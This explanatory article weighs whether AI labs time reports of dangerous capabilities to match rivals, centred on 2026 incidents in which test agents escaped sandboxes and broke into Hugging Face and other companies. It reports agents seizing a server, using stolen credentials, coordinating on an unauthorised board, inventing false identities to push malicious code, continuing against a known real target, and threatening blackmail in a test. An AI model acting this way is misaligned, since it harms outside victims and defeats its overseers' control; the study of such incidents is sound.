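# Do AI labs time their reports of dangerous capabilities to match their rivals?

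## The claim and the explanations that compete with it

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported that its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Nine days later Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into three organisations. The question is whether AI labs time such reports to match their rivals, or whether the reports come out close together for some other reason.

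A *safety disclosure* is a lab's public report of a dangerous capability, safety incident or misuse case involving its own models. Much of what outsiders know about dangerous behaviour in AI models comes from these disclosures, so a lab's reasons for publishing or withholding them affect what regulators, investors and everyone else can know. Critics have called the disclosures advertising, a lobbying tactic and a pitch to shareholders. Defenders answer that lab leaders believe their own warnings and have repeated them for years.

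### How labs find and report danger

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. While developing a model, a lab runs capability evaluations, which test what the model can do, and some of these measure dangerous skills. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, testers hide secret information on another machine and instruct the model to break in and retrieve it by any method. Anthropic began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with 40 of these challenges and has since added other tests.

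Labs often remove protections for these tests to measure the most a model could do. OpenAI ran its July test without the classifiers, or automatic filters, that block dangerous requests in its public products. The model therefore runs inside a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the internet and from the company's other systems. A sandbox can have deliberate openings, such as the intermediary server through which OpenAI let models install software packages. If a model gets out of the sandbox during a test, it can break into real systems.

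Labs publish many of their results in a system card, the document that accompanies a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) likens system cards to product labels and points out that companies volunteer them. The card for Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, ran to 120 pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is dated 7 April 2026, the day the company announced that it would not make the model generally available. A card usually comes out with its model, so the publication date of a test result tends to follow the product schedule, and two labs that launch in the same week will probably also publish warnings that week.

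A safety framework is a lab's written policy that sets thresholds of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one requires. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity if it amplifies existing threats, and the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack from a high-level goal. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to pass the Critical threshold, according to News Anyway's *AI Model Containment Failures Expose Cracks in Frontier Safety Testing* (2026). The policy commits OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards, as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* noted after the July break-in.

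Thresholds leave room for judgement. In February 2026 Fortune reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of releasing a model with a High cybersecurity rating without the extra safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Crossing a threshold can require a lab to take a step that it must explain in public, but the lab's own staff decide whether a model has crossed it.

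Safety disclosures cover three kinds of event. A *capability finding* is a test result showing that a model can do something dangerous, whether or not any harm occurred. In the best-known example, from the Claude Opus 4 system card, the model frequently threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced in a fictional office scenario. A *safety incident* occurs when a model does something harmful or unauthorised, in testing or in use. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* lists several that OpenAI published in September 2026, including models that concealed mistakes, fabricated a citation and uploaded files to the public internet. A *misuse report* describes people using a model to do harm, as when Anthropic announced in November 2025 that a group it believed to be Chinese and state-sponsored had used its coding tool to hack a small number of targets. A capability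 finding may make the lab's product look good, whereas a safety incident usually shows that the lab failed to control its model.

The dates matter as much as the kind of event. The *discovery date* is the day a lab learned of an incident or finding, not the day it happened or the day the lab published it. These dates can be months apart. In August 2026, Anthropic found an incident from January. It also isn't always clear when a lab "learned" of something. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June 2026, and that staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. Someone who dates the discovery from the alert will judge OpenAI's speed differently from someone who dates it from when the company understood the alert.

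### Closeness, causation and motive

People who suspect labs of matching each other's warnings often treat three separate claims as one: that the reports are published close together, that one report causes the next, and that the motive is competitive.

Closeness in time is the easiest to show. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed break-ins by their models within about a month in the summer of 2026, as TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* observed. But whether disclosures form a cluster depends on which ones the observer counts. In one week of September 2026, OpenAI published its list of six incidents and Anthropic published figures on how much of its research Claude now leads. Both disclosures concerned control over AI, but only OpenAI's listed things that had gone wrong. A single lab can also produce a cluster. The day before its July report, OpenAI had described a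 separate case in which a model escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Showing that one report caused another requires evidence that the later report would not have appeared, or would not have appeared when it did, without the earlier one. Such evidence exists for the July pair, because Anthropic wrote that it began its review in response to OpenAI's disclosure. The motive is still unclear, since a lab could react to a rival's accident because it wants to check its own logs for similar problems or because it wants a share of the headlines. Distinguishing these motives would require internal messages, or a pattern in what the lab chose to publish, when, and in how much detail.

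### Six explanations

*Publicity matching* is the explanation that, after a rival reports danger, a lab does the same to win attention, capital or influence. For this to hold, the rival's report must make the lab's own report more valuable, perhaps because journalists are already covering the subject or because silence now looks like weakness. LeiTech, a technology outlet, compares safety reports to smartphone benchmark scores, where a maker that refuses the test seems to lack confidence in its product. It also asserts that Google "countered" Anthropic's blackmail finding with a report on state-backed hackers, but it gives no date for Google's report and no evidence that Google was responding to anyone.

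In *sheltering*, by contrast, a lab expects its report to hurt it, and holds the report until a rival's report makes it less damaging to release. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), drawing on reporting by Axios, said OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed monitors and guardrails, most of them unpublished and not known to have caused tangible harm. With that many incidents, a lab could probably find something to publish in almost any week. The backlog is evidence that labs could time their reports this way, but little evidence of whether any did.

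Under *prompted search*, a rival's report leads a lab to look for and find similar events of its own. This explanation is more innocent than deliberate timing, but it implies that the lab had not looked properly before. A search can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first scan covered roughly 141,000 test transcripts but missed the January incident, which turned up only when staff were assembling files for METR, an outside evaluation organisation.

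*Common cause* covers cases in which labs report together because the same thing affects them all. Their models may reach a dangerous skill at about the same time, or a law may set them the same deadline. They may also share a supplier. TechRadar reported that models from both Anthropic and Meta reached the internet during tests by the same contractor, Irregular. Plans to list on the stock market could be another common cause. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced in early June 2026 that they had filed preliminary papers for a listing, and two companies seeking investors at the same time might both publish alarming material as self-interested publicity, without either matching the other.

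A *forced disclosure* is a report that a lab makes because a victim, journalist or outside researcher has exposed the matter or is about to. The outsider sets the timing, whatever the lab's competitors are doing. OpenAI's July report was partly forced, because Hugging Face, whose systems the models had entered, had publicly described the intrusion the week before.

The remaining possibility is coincidence. In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were each releasing models roughly every four to six weeks, according to Daily Sabah. Suppose a rival publishes a warning with every release, on a five-week cycle unrelated to anyone else's. The chance that its next warning falls within seven days after a given report is then 7/35, or one in five. With three such rivals, the chance that at least one follows within the week is 1 − (4/5)³, or about 49%. These figures are too high for dramatic reports, because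 many releases bring no striking warning, but a single pair of reports published close together is still weak evidence of deliberate timing when labs publish this often.

The explanations differ in what an observer should expect to find in the record.

| Explanation | Discovery date | Severity and detail of the report | What stays unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity matching | Before or after the rival's report | Dramatic; much on the model's power, little on staff errors | Dull failures, and those that make the lab look careless |
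| Sheltering | Before the rival's report, possibly by months | No worse than the rival's case; vague about dates | Anything worse than rivals have admitted |
| Prompted search | After the rival's report | Resembles the rival's case in kind; includes dull and embarrassing results; describes the search | Events outside the search, or that it missed |
| Common cause | Near the rival's discovery date, or near a shared event or deadline | Similar across labs, with the same contractor, skill or legal category | Events that the shared cause does not touch |
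| Forced disclosure | Before the outsider's exposure, or as a result of it | Close to what the outsider already knows; grows as more emerges | Whatever no outsider has found |
| Coincidence | Unrelated to the rival's report | Unrelated to the rival's report | The same kinds of event as at any other time |

Of the evidence in the table, the discovery date best separates sheltering from prompted search, but in most cases the lab is the only source for it. Publicity matching is harder to test by dates, because a lab seeking attention could use old news or new, so the report's details are more useful evidence. Quanta Magazine describes a much-repeated story from the system card of GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, which the company told without mentioning the prompts and interventions of the humans involved. Leaving out the human help makes a model look more capable than it was. A report that dwells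 on a misconfigured server or an unread log has the opposite effect, so publicity matching explains it poorly.

More than one of these explanations can also be true at once. A rival's report may prompt a lab to search honestly for dangerous capabilities, after which its communications staff choose the most striking result and the best day to publish it.

### The argument that danger sells

Publicity matching seems plausible largely because of a wider argument, that a company gains by warning about its own products. That argument predates the current race. In 2019, OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages after warning that people could use it to mass-produce propaganda. The Blaze recalled that episode when Anthropic withheld Mythos.

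The journalist Rachyl Jones made the marketing argument about Anthropic's misuse report of November 2025 the day after it came out. In *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic’s marketing*, Jones (2025) wrote that in AI marketing, "the more apocalyptic the better". Jones argued that the hackers' choice of Claude over Chinese models advertised Anthropic's lead, and that the report placed the company at the centre of a shift towards automated attacks that only stronger AI defences could meet. Jones added that self-reporting pleases regulators and that none of Anthropic's disclosures had ruined its reputation. Jones also gave evidence on the other side, citing research that links scandals to lower intentions to buy and a warning from Australian academics that vague or repetitive disclosures make consumers sceptical.

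Others see a political purpose. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", in a post quoted by Pietsch (2025), *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the firms they govern. Sacks held that Anthropic was frightening states into regulation that damaged start-ups. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published the opposite argument, that executives' talk of danger helps to hold off regulation. The main effect of the same warnings cannot be both to encourage regulation and to hold it off, which suggests that the claim that "fear is a strategy" must be much more specific before anyone can test it.

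Gary Marcus, an academic and prominent critic of AI hype, thinks the labs' talk of slowing down is aimed at investors. It "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", he said in The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026). Both companies were preparing initial public offerings, their first sales of shares to the public. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) says critics call the practice "doom marketing". *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the same suspicion about Mythos. An admirer saw Anthropic giving up enormous revenue for safety, but the post suggests that the model may not have been ready and that the announcement may have served to build excitement before the listing.

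These critics are mostly explaining why labs warn at all. Marcus was discussing proposals for a slowdown, and Sacks was answering a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. If warning of danger benefits a lab, it does so in any month, so the argument predicts a steady stream of warnings. It predicts clusters only if we also assume that a rival's warning makes a lab's own warning more beneficial.

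### The reply that the warnings are sincere

The usual reply is that the labs' leaders were giving these warnings long before there were shares to sell. Daily Sabah noted, in the article that carried Marcus's criticism, that OpenAI has called since 2023 for an international authority with power to limit the growth of AI capability. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), that the company had been asking for regulation for several years. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), the technology editor Reed Albergotti weighed Sacks's charge, concluded that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it", and attributed the quarrel to a real philosophical divide.

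Anthropic also met a backlash on social media when it published the Claude Opus 4 results. Today Headline's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* raised the worry that other companies would respond by revealing less, which would be the opposite of matching. Platformer called the marketing theory of the July break-in "ridiculous", since OpenAI had lost control of its models, the models had hacked a partner, and law enforcement had become involved. The columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, took more seriously the idea that OpenAI might present a security failure as proof of its models' power, but doubted that the benefit could outweigh the risk.

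A lab can believe its warnings and still use publicity deliberately. In an interview quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team said that the point of the blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers". A lab could have that aim whatever its rivals were doing. Someone who believes that AI is dangerous also has good reason to publish when people are paying attention, which may well be the week after a competitor's accident. A long record of warnings is therefore good evidence that labs mean what they say, but weak evidence about how they choose when to publish.

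A lab's report of a dangerous incident is harder to dismiss as marketing when the lab gives something up in response. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company paused training after the July break-in, and Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that no company would invent an incident that made it do so. Alexander promised to retract the point if it turned out that OpenAI had needed the pause anyway to rearrange its processors. AI Central's *Profitable Panic*, an October 2026 newsletter piece, objected that the training freeze had not interrupted OpenAI's commercial products. That objection concerns how much OpenAI gave up and does not cast doubt on the break-in itself. The marketing theory is much stronger as an account of how labs present such events than as a claim that they invented them.

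## The hacking disclosures of July and August 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent had spread through several internal systems over a weekend and reached some internal data and credentials (passwords and access keys). Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was or which AI model it ran on, and had reported the break-in to law enforcement. Over the next three weeks OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Meta all reported that models under test had broken into other people's systems or tried to.

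### The sequence of reports

On 17 July OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data. Two days later, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and began shutting the test down the same day, but saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack, and that its own investigation had turned up an OpenAI server name. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identified this exchange as the moment when OpenAI realised it was the attacker. OpenAI told the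 public the next day.

The agents reached the internet on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI published quickly, eight days after the intrusion ended and one day after linking the intrusion to its own models.

But OpenAI staff had seen warning signs for weeks. On 26 May agents got onto the internet through an internal server, and around that time an internal team noticed that agents were going online without permission. After the 27 June alert, on-call staff let the test continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the same server. They took it offline, closed the gaps they had found and let cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day. In its August report OpenAI conceded that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

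The early signals all came before the Hugging Face break-in. But if what matters is when OpenAI discovered that its models were getting out of their test environments, someone at the company knew roughly eight weeks before the public did. In its 21 July post, OpenAI did not mention these signals and credited its security team with discovering the activity internally.

Further details came out slowly and under pressure. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the incident at a press event on 23 July, Fortune (2026) reported, and the next day the company promised a technical report without giving a date. On 28 July Hugging Face published a 23-page account of the attack, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its existing post, according to a later Fortune (2026) article. In one of them, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also used exposed credentials on other companies'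 services. The full report appeared on 26 August, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still had questions that OpenAI had not answered.

Anthropic had begun checking its own tests on Thursday 23 July. It found three incidents by the next day, notified the three victims on Monday 27 July and published on Thursday 30 July. The earliest incidents dated from April.

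AISI's incident began after OpenAI's admission. On 25 July the institute started a routine cybersecurity evaluation in which it deliberately gave models internet access, and on the morning of 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving the test systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented false identities to pressure a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. It told GitHub, where much of the activity took place, before publishing.

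AISI informed OpenAI on 3 August. The next day OpenAI (2026) published *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, which linked to AISI's report. It also disclosed a separate incident, reported to OpenAI by the testing contractor Irregular on 29 July, in which an OpenAI model had exploited a real website during a test. In *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches*, Cai and Satter (2026) noted that the case mirrored what Anthropic had disclosed the week before, and that OpenAI had widened its investigation in late July after finding evidence of other breakouts.

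Before Meta disclosed the incident, Mann reported in The Information's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing unnamed sources, that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the break-in on Wednesday 5 August and blamed an error by Irregular, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). In a letter about Meta's safeguards that month, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) could identify the victim only as an undisclosed third party.

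The table below sets out these dates. It includes Google, whose case became public only in September but came from the same contractor's tests.

| Report | When it happened | When the reporting organisation learned | When victims were told | When the public was told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Week of 13 July | Hugging Face was the victim | 16 July |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face break-in | 8–13 July | 19 July (alert); 20 July (link to Hugging Face) | 20 July | 21 July |
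| Anthropic: three incidents | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July, but one victim still out of reach on 30 July | 30 July |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | Before publication | By 4 August |
| OpenAI: AISI's tests | 25–28 July | 3 August | Before publication, by AISI | 4 August |
| OpenAI: Irregular's tests | Before 29 July | 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August |
| Meta | Before August | Late July | By the end of August | 5 August, after a press report |
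| Google | May | Late July | By 18 September | 18 September, after a press report |

### Who can confirm the dates

Most of the dates on which a lab "learned" of an incident come from the lab itself, which would look worse if the true date were earlier. The 20 July date for OpenAI's link to Hugging Face is more reliable than most because it came from an exchange between two companies, either of which could contradict the other. The dates before that exchange can't be checked this way.

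Outside reviewers have done little to test the disclosures. OpenAI invited METR and the safety group Redwood Research to examine what its agents had done. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, wrote in a summary with the same title that OpenAI had defined that week as the scope of the incident. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board that week.

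They studied how the models behaved, not what the staff knew. The week they studied also began after the alerts of 27 June and 5 July and ended before OpenAI traced the attack to itself. To learn what OpenAI's employees knew and when, the public depends on the company's own report and on CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI engaged to validate its key findings.

Anthropic agreed to broader terms than OpenAI did. Under the agreement, announced on 9 September, METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The investigation was to last eight weeks, with an option to extend, according to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. These terms let METR ask staff when they first suspected that Claude had reached the internet. The week-long scope at OpenAI hardly allowed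 that kind of question. METR's report of 5 November about Anthropic does not cover this. It concerned the speed of the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* explains that it was separate from the hacking investigation.

### Anthropic's report

Anthropic's report is the best test of whether one lab's disclosure caused another's, because Anthropic said OpenAI's disclosure prompted its review and gave a timetable. Anthropic had looked for the same problem OpenAI had disclosed, a model reaching the internet from a test environment that should have been closed.

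The review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have got online. Six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, led to break-ins. Anthropic counted three incidents because four of the six runs hit the same organisation. Break-ins were so rare that staff reading a sample of transcripts would probably never have come across one. A targeted search found suspicious transcripts on its first day, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. The evidence had been in the company's files since April, so Anthropic could have found it with a search that spring.

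Anthropic would probably not have published its report that summer without OpenAI's disclosure. No outsider was about to expose the break-ins. Neither of the two victims Anthropic reached had noticed anything, and Irregular, which had built the tests, did not know they were connected to the internet. Finding the break-ins required a search, which Anthropic began two days after OpenAI's disclosure gave it a reason to look.

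The dates make it unlikely that Anthropic already knew and waited for a rival to go first. Anthropic kept running its cybersecurity tests until 23 July, so if it had known about the fault, it would have been letting its models attack strangers for weeks while it waited for a convenient moment to say so. OpenAI's statement also fits Anthropic's account of the following week. Anthropic says it told Irregular on 27 July, and OpenAI, which has no reason to protect Anthropic, says it heard about a similar case from Irregular on 29 July. An Anthropic employee could still have noticed something earlier and failed to pass it on.

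Anthropic's disclosure doesn't look much like advertising for a powerful model, either. Anthropic wrote that Claude had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and had found no complex vulnerabilities. It admitted that nobody had been watching the tests in real time. One model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data and carried on after recognising that the company was real. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers. In its post of 21 July, by contrast, OpenAI described an "unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited security teams to apply for access to its models.

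Where Anthropic's report does look competitive is at the end. After commending OpenAI for publishing, Anthropic lists four ways in which its own case was different:

- Anthropic found its incidents by searching for them, before the victims had noticed.
- Claude went through an open connection, whereas OpenAI's models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape.
- The failure lay more in the set-up and running of the tests than in the model's alignment, meaning how far its behaviour matches what its developers intend.
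- The newest of the three Claude models stopped once it realised that its target was real.

Each point is defensible but can also be read less favorably. Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents within days, whereas some of Anthropic's victims went about three months without knowing about the break-ins. The claim that the test set-up was mostly at fault is hard to reconcile with the behavior of the model that knew it was attacking a real company and continued. Anthropic gave the newest model's restraint as one reason for "cautious optimism", although it had cautioned earlier in the same report that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

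If Anthropic was competing with OpenAI here, it was trying to look more careful, not more dangerous. A reader who compares the two companies on Anthropic's four points will think better of Anthropic. The search could still have been honest. The engineers could have gone through the logs because OpenAI's accident alarmed them, and whoever wrote up the results could still have wanted a favourable comparison. Such a search would explain why the report came out in the last week of July, but not why it ended with a list of differences from OpenAI.

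Anthropic may also have had a reason to hurry. By 29 July Irregular had told at least one competitor, OpenAI, about a break-in from the same tests, and the first company to disclose the shared fault could describe it in its own words. Anthropic published the next day, before it had reached the third victim. There is no evidence that Anthropic knew what Irregular had told OpenAI, and a three-day gap between notifying victims and publishing is not suspicious in itself.

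### Irregular and the labs that shared it

Several leading labs rely on Irregular to test their models, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). In one of Irregular's scenarios, a model plays a malicious employee who tries to get into a company's database. Irregular's engineers made up a company name that turned out to match a real internet address. The test machines were connected to the internet by mistake, so some models targeted the real site. Irregular used the scenario on several customers' models, so each of those labs had much the same accident.

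This shared fault is a common cause of the incidents, but it explains their resemblance better than it explains the timing of the reports. The faulty tests had been running since at least April, and for months they led to no disclosures. The reports came close together because the discovery of the fault spread from one company to the next. OpenAI's admission on 21 July led Anthropic to search its logs. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular, after reviewing its own records, told the other labs within days. OpenAI's first disclosure thus led, through Anthropic and Irregular, to the discovery of another OpenAI incident.

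Irregular is also the only organisation in the sequence to have openly admitted timing its report by other companies' reports. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, it said it had held the post until "all relevant customers" had commented in public, out of respect for their own processes. That cannot be right as stated, because Google was a customer, Irregular had told it about its break-ins in late July, and Google said nothing in public until 18 September. Later in the post, Irregular wrote that the timing had allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures, which is closer to the truth.

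Earlier that month, Irregular had declined to tell reporters whether other clients were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. A contractor with an interest in keeping its customers' confidence therefore helped decide what the public knew in August about the extent of the problem.

Irregular also argued that the labs' disclosures did not describe separate incidents, because they all went back to a single scenario. This contradicts Anthropic's account, in which its three incidents came from three different scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared root cause does not make several events into one. He added that Irregular's post, which gave no dates for the break-ins, contained nothing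 an outside reader could prove false.

The contractor, Irregular, does not account for all the incidents, since it was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in or AISI's incident. ComplexDiscovery, which also lists the Chinese lab Moonshot AI among the developers involved, warned against treating the four cases as the same kind of escape. In the Hugging Face case, models broke out of a closed environment. In Irregular's tests, the environment was open by mistake, and at AISI it was open on purpose.

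### What Google and xAI said

Google had a similar incident to disclose but did not publish when its rivals did. Gemini, developed by Google's DeepMind lab, had got into three companies' systems in May during Irregular's tests, and Google learned of it at the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta then published very similar accounts within about a week of one another. Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Google said there was no need for an announcement because the model had stopped each time before doing further damage and its safeguards had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies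 During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

Google's silence is hard to reconcile with two of the explanations. If a rival's disclosure makes a lab's own more valuable, early August was the best time for Google to publish, especially since it could report that its model had stopped on its own. If labs wait for rivals' disclosures to give them cover, Google had that too, because three competitors had admitted to the same accident with the same contractor. Google seems to have judged that saying nothing was better than disclosing for either reason, and it stayed silent for about seven weeks, until a newspaper found out.

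xAI, Elon Musk's lab, was not among the labs that The Business Times listed in September as having disclosed break-ins during Irregular's tests. Irregular said that it had notified all the labs concerned, but it did not publish a list of its customers. xAI may have had nothing to report. From outside, though, Google's silence in August looked just the same, and Google was sitting on three break-ins.

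### Sheltering, exposure and chance

OpenAI's second report, of 4 August, is the best candidate for sheltering. OpenAI learned of the Irregular case on 29 July, the day before Anthropic published, and disclosed it five days after Anthropic had made that kind of accident familiar. The post began with AISI's incident, in which a rival's model took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's two did no known harm. It then described the Irregular case, in which an OpenAI model had broken into a real website and used credentials to operate it. Someone who wanted to soften bad news might well arrange it this way.

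However, Anthropic also took six days to publish its incidents after finding them, and AISI took about a week. Labs need some time to notify victims and check the facts, so a delay of this length does not require a strategic explanation. OpenAI would also have known that Anthropic's report had drawn journalists' attention to the Irregular tests, and that someone would soon ask which other labs had used them.

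Meta's case shows how a press leak can make it impossible to tell whether a lab would have disclosed voluntarily. Irregular told the affected labs in late July, so by 5 August Meta had known for only about a week, roughly as long as the other labs had known when they published voluntarily. Meta may have been preparing an announcement or planning to keep quiet as Google did. Once The Information had the story, Meta's confirmation was forced either way, and nobody outside the company could find out which it had intended.

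Meta's wording is more revealing than its timing. In a statement carried by Shepparton News, Meta said that its model had acted "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies". Irregular made the same argument about Google in September, saying in TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* that the issue had already been reported. Both companies used earlier disclosures to make a new one look like old news. Labs would gain the same benefit from sheltering, but Meta and Google got some of it without choosing when to publish.

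Hugging Face's exposure of the attack also did much to prompt OpenAI's first report. Hugging Face had described the attack publicly, reported it to law enforcement and collected evidence that included an OpenAI server name. By the time OpenAI's staff called on 20 July, Hugging Face was likely to identify the attacker eventually. OpenAI could choose how to describe its role but had little chance of keeping it secret. It then expanded its account in stages, from the post of 21 July to the bullet points of 28 July, a conference talk in early August and the full report on 26 August, which is also typical of a company responding to what others already know.

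Only AISI's incident looks like a coincidence. The institute described the evaluation as routine, and an automatic alert about network traffic revealed the problem, not a search prompted by OpenAI or Anthropic. AISI started the evaluation four days after OpenAI's admission and two days after Anthropic had halted its own cybersecurity tests, but still gave the models internet access, as was standard in its cybersecurity testing. It later acknowledged that it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic responded quickly, but a disclosure by a rival or peer does not automatically make others check.

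Labs could have published older cases if they had wanted to match OpenAI at once. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of incidents, across all the major AI companies, in which agents acted against their developers' wishes. The incidents the labs published after 21 July were new to them. Anthropic had found its incidents that week, and Irregular and AISI had only just told OpenAI about the others.

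### Were the reports a stunt?

Some people suspected from the start that the incidents were a publicity stunt. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that commentators had asked whether they were meant to show off how powerful the developers' new tools were. The programmer Martin Alderson asked in a headline whether the Hugging Face attack was the first known runaway agent or "a very bad marketing stunt". Willison (2026), who linked to Alderson's piece and keeps a running log of the incidents, joked in August that Gemini needed to catch up with its rivals, and in September that it had finally caught up on "Felony Bench". The joke works because people are used to seeing labs compete on benchmark scores, so a list of break-ins can look like another ranking.

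What OpenAI chose to publish gives some basis for suspicion. In July it stressed how advanced its models' skills were and argued that defenders needed the same capabilities. The unheeded alerts, which made the company look careless, did not come out until August. A lab trying to match a rival's publicity would probably write a report similar to the July one, with plenty about the model's power and little about staff errors. But OpenAI had no rival's report to match, because it was the first of the labs to publish.

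The main reply, which Casey Newton made in Platformer, is that these were damaging admissions. Documents published since then strengthen it. Hugging Face had reported a crime to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, so OpenAI was identifying itself as the source of that crime. Anthropic told three organisations that its models had broken into their systems, and at least two of them would not otherwise have known. The Record noted that the break-ins could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws. Companies that court controversy don't usually do so by giving evidence to potential plaintiffs.

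AISI's report also counts against the idea that the behaviour was invented or greatly exaggerated. AISI is a government body with no model to sell, and it was reporting an embarrassing failure of its own. Its account of Mythos 5's behaviour, including the false identities and attempts to deceive a real person, is more alarming than most of what Anthropic had published about itself five days earlier.

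These objections don't rule out a narrower version of the publicity theory, in which alarming disclosures may help only a company that has to persuade new investors that its technology is extraordinary. OpenAI and Anthropic, which disclosed their own incidents before the press reported them, were both preparing their stock-market listings. Meta and Google, which waited for journalists, are large, publicly traded companies whose income does not depend mainly on having the most capable model. Four companies are too few to test the theory, and the same split would appear if OpenAI and Anthropic had stronger habits of publishing safety research.

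But OpenAI's other conduct that summer fits the theory badly. Its agents had also taken over a German-language wiki. Reuters, which made the takeover public in September, reported that OpenAI had chosen not to disclose it before then. If OpenAI had regarded break-ins by its models as good advertising, it would have had good reason to announce that one too.

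## Other warnings that came close together in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, one lab's disclosure led to others, largely because it prompted people to search their own records. Some observers think labs had been responding to each other's warnings for much longer. In May 2026, the columnist Rob Walker wrote in Fast Company Middle East that the big AI companies "seem to be trying to out-warn each other" (*AI’s got a brand problem. The CEOs aren’t helping*).

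Pairs of warnings are easy to find. The table lists five, from four episodes.

| Subject | Earlier report | Later report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Anthropic, 24 February 2025 | OpenAI, 25 February 2025 | 1 day |
| Biological weapons | Anthropic, 22 May 2025 | OpenAI, 18 June 2025 | 27 days |
| Misuse by hackers | Google, 5 November 2025 | Anthropic, 13 November 2025 | 8 days |
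| Restricted cybersecurity models | Anthropic, 7 April 2026 | OpenAI, 14 April 2026 | 7 days |
| AI that improves itself | Anthropic, 4 June 2026 | OpenAI, 8 June 2026 | 4 days |

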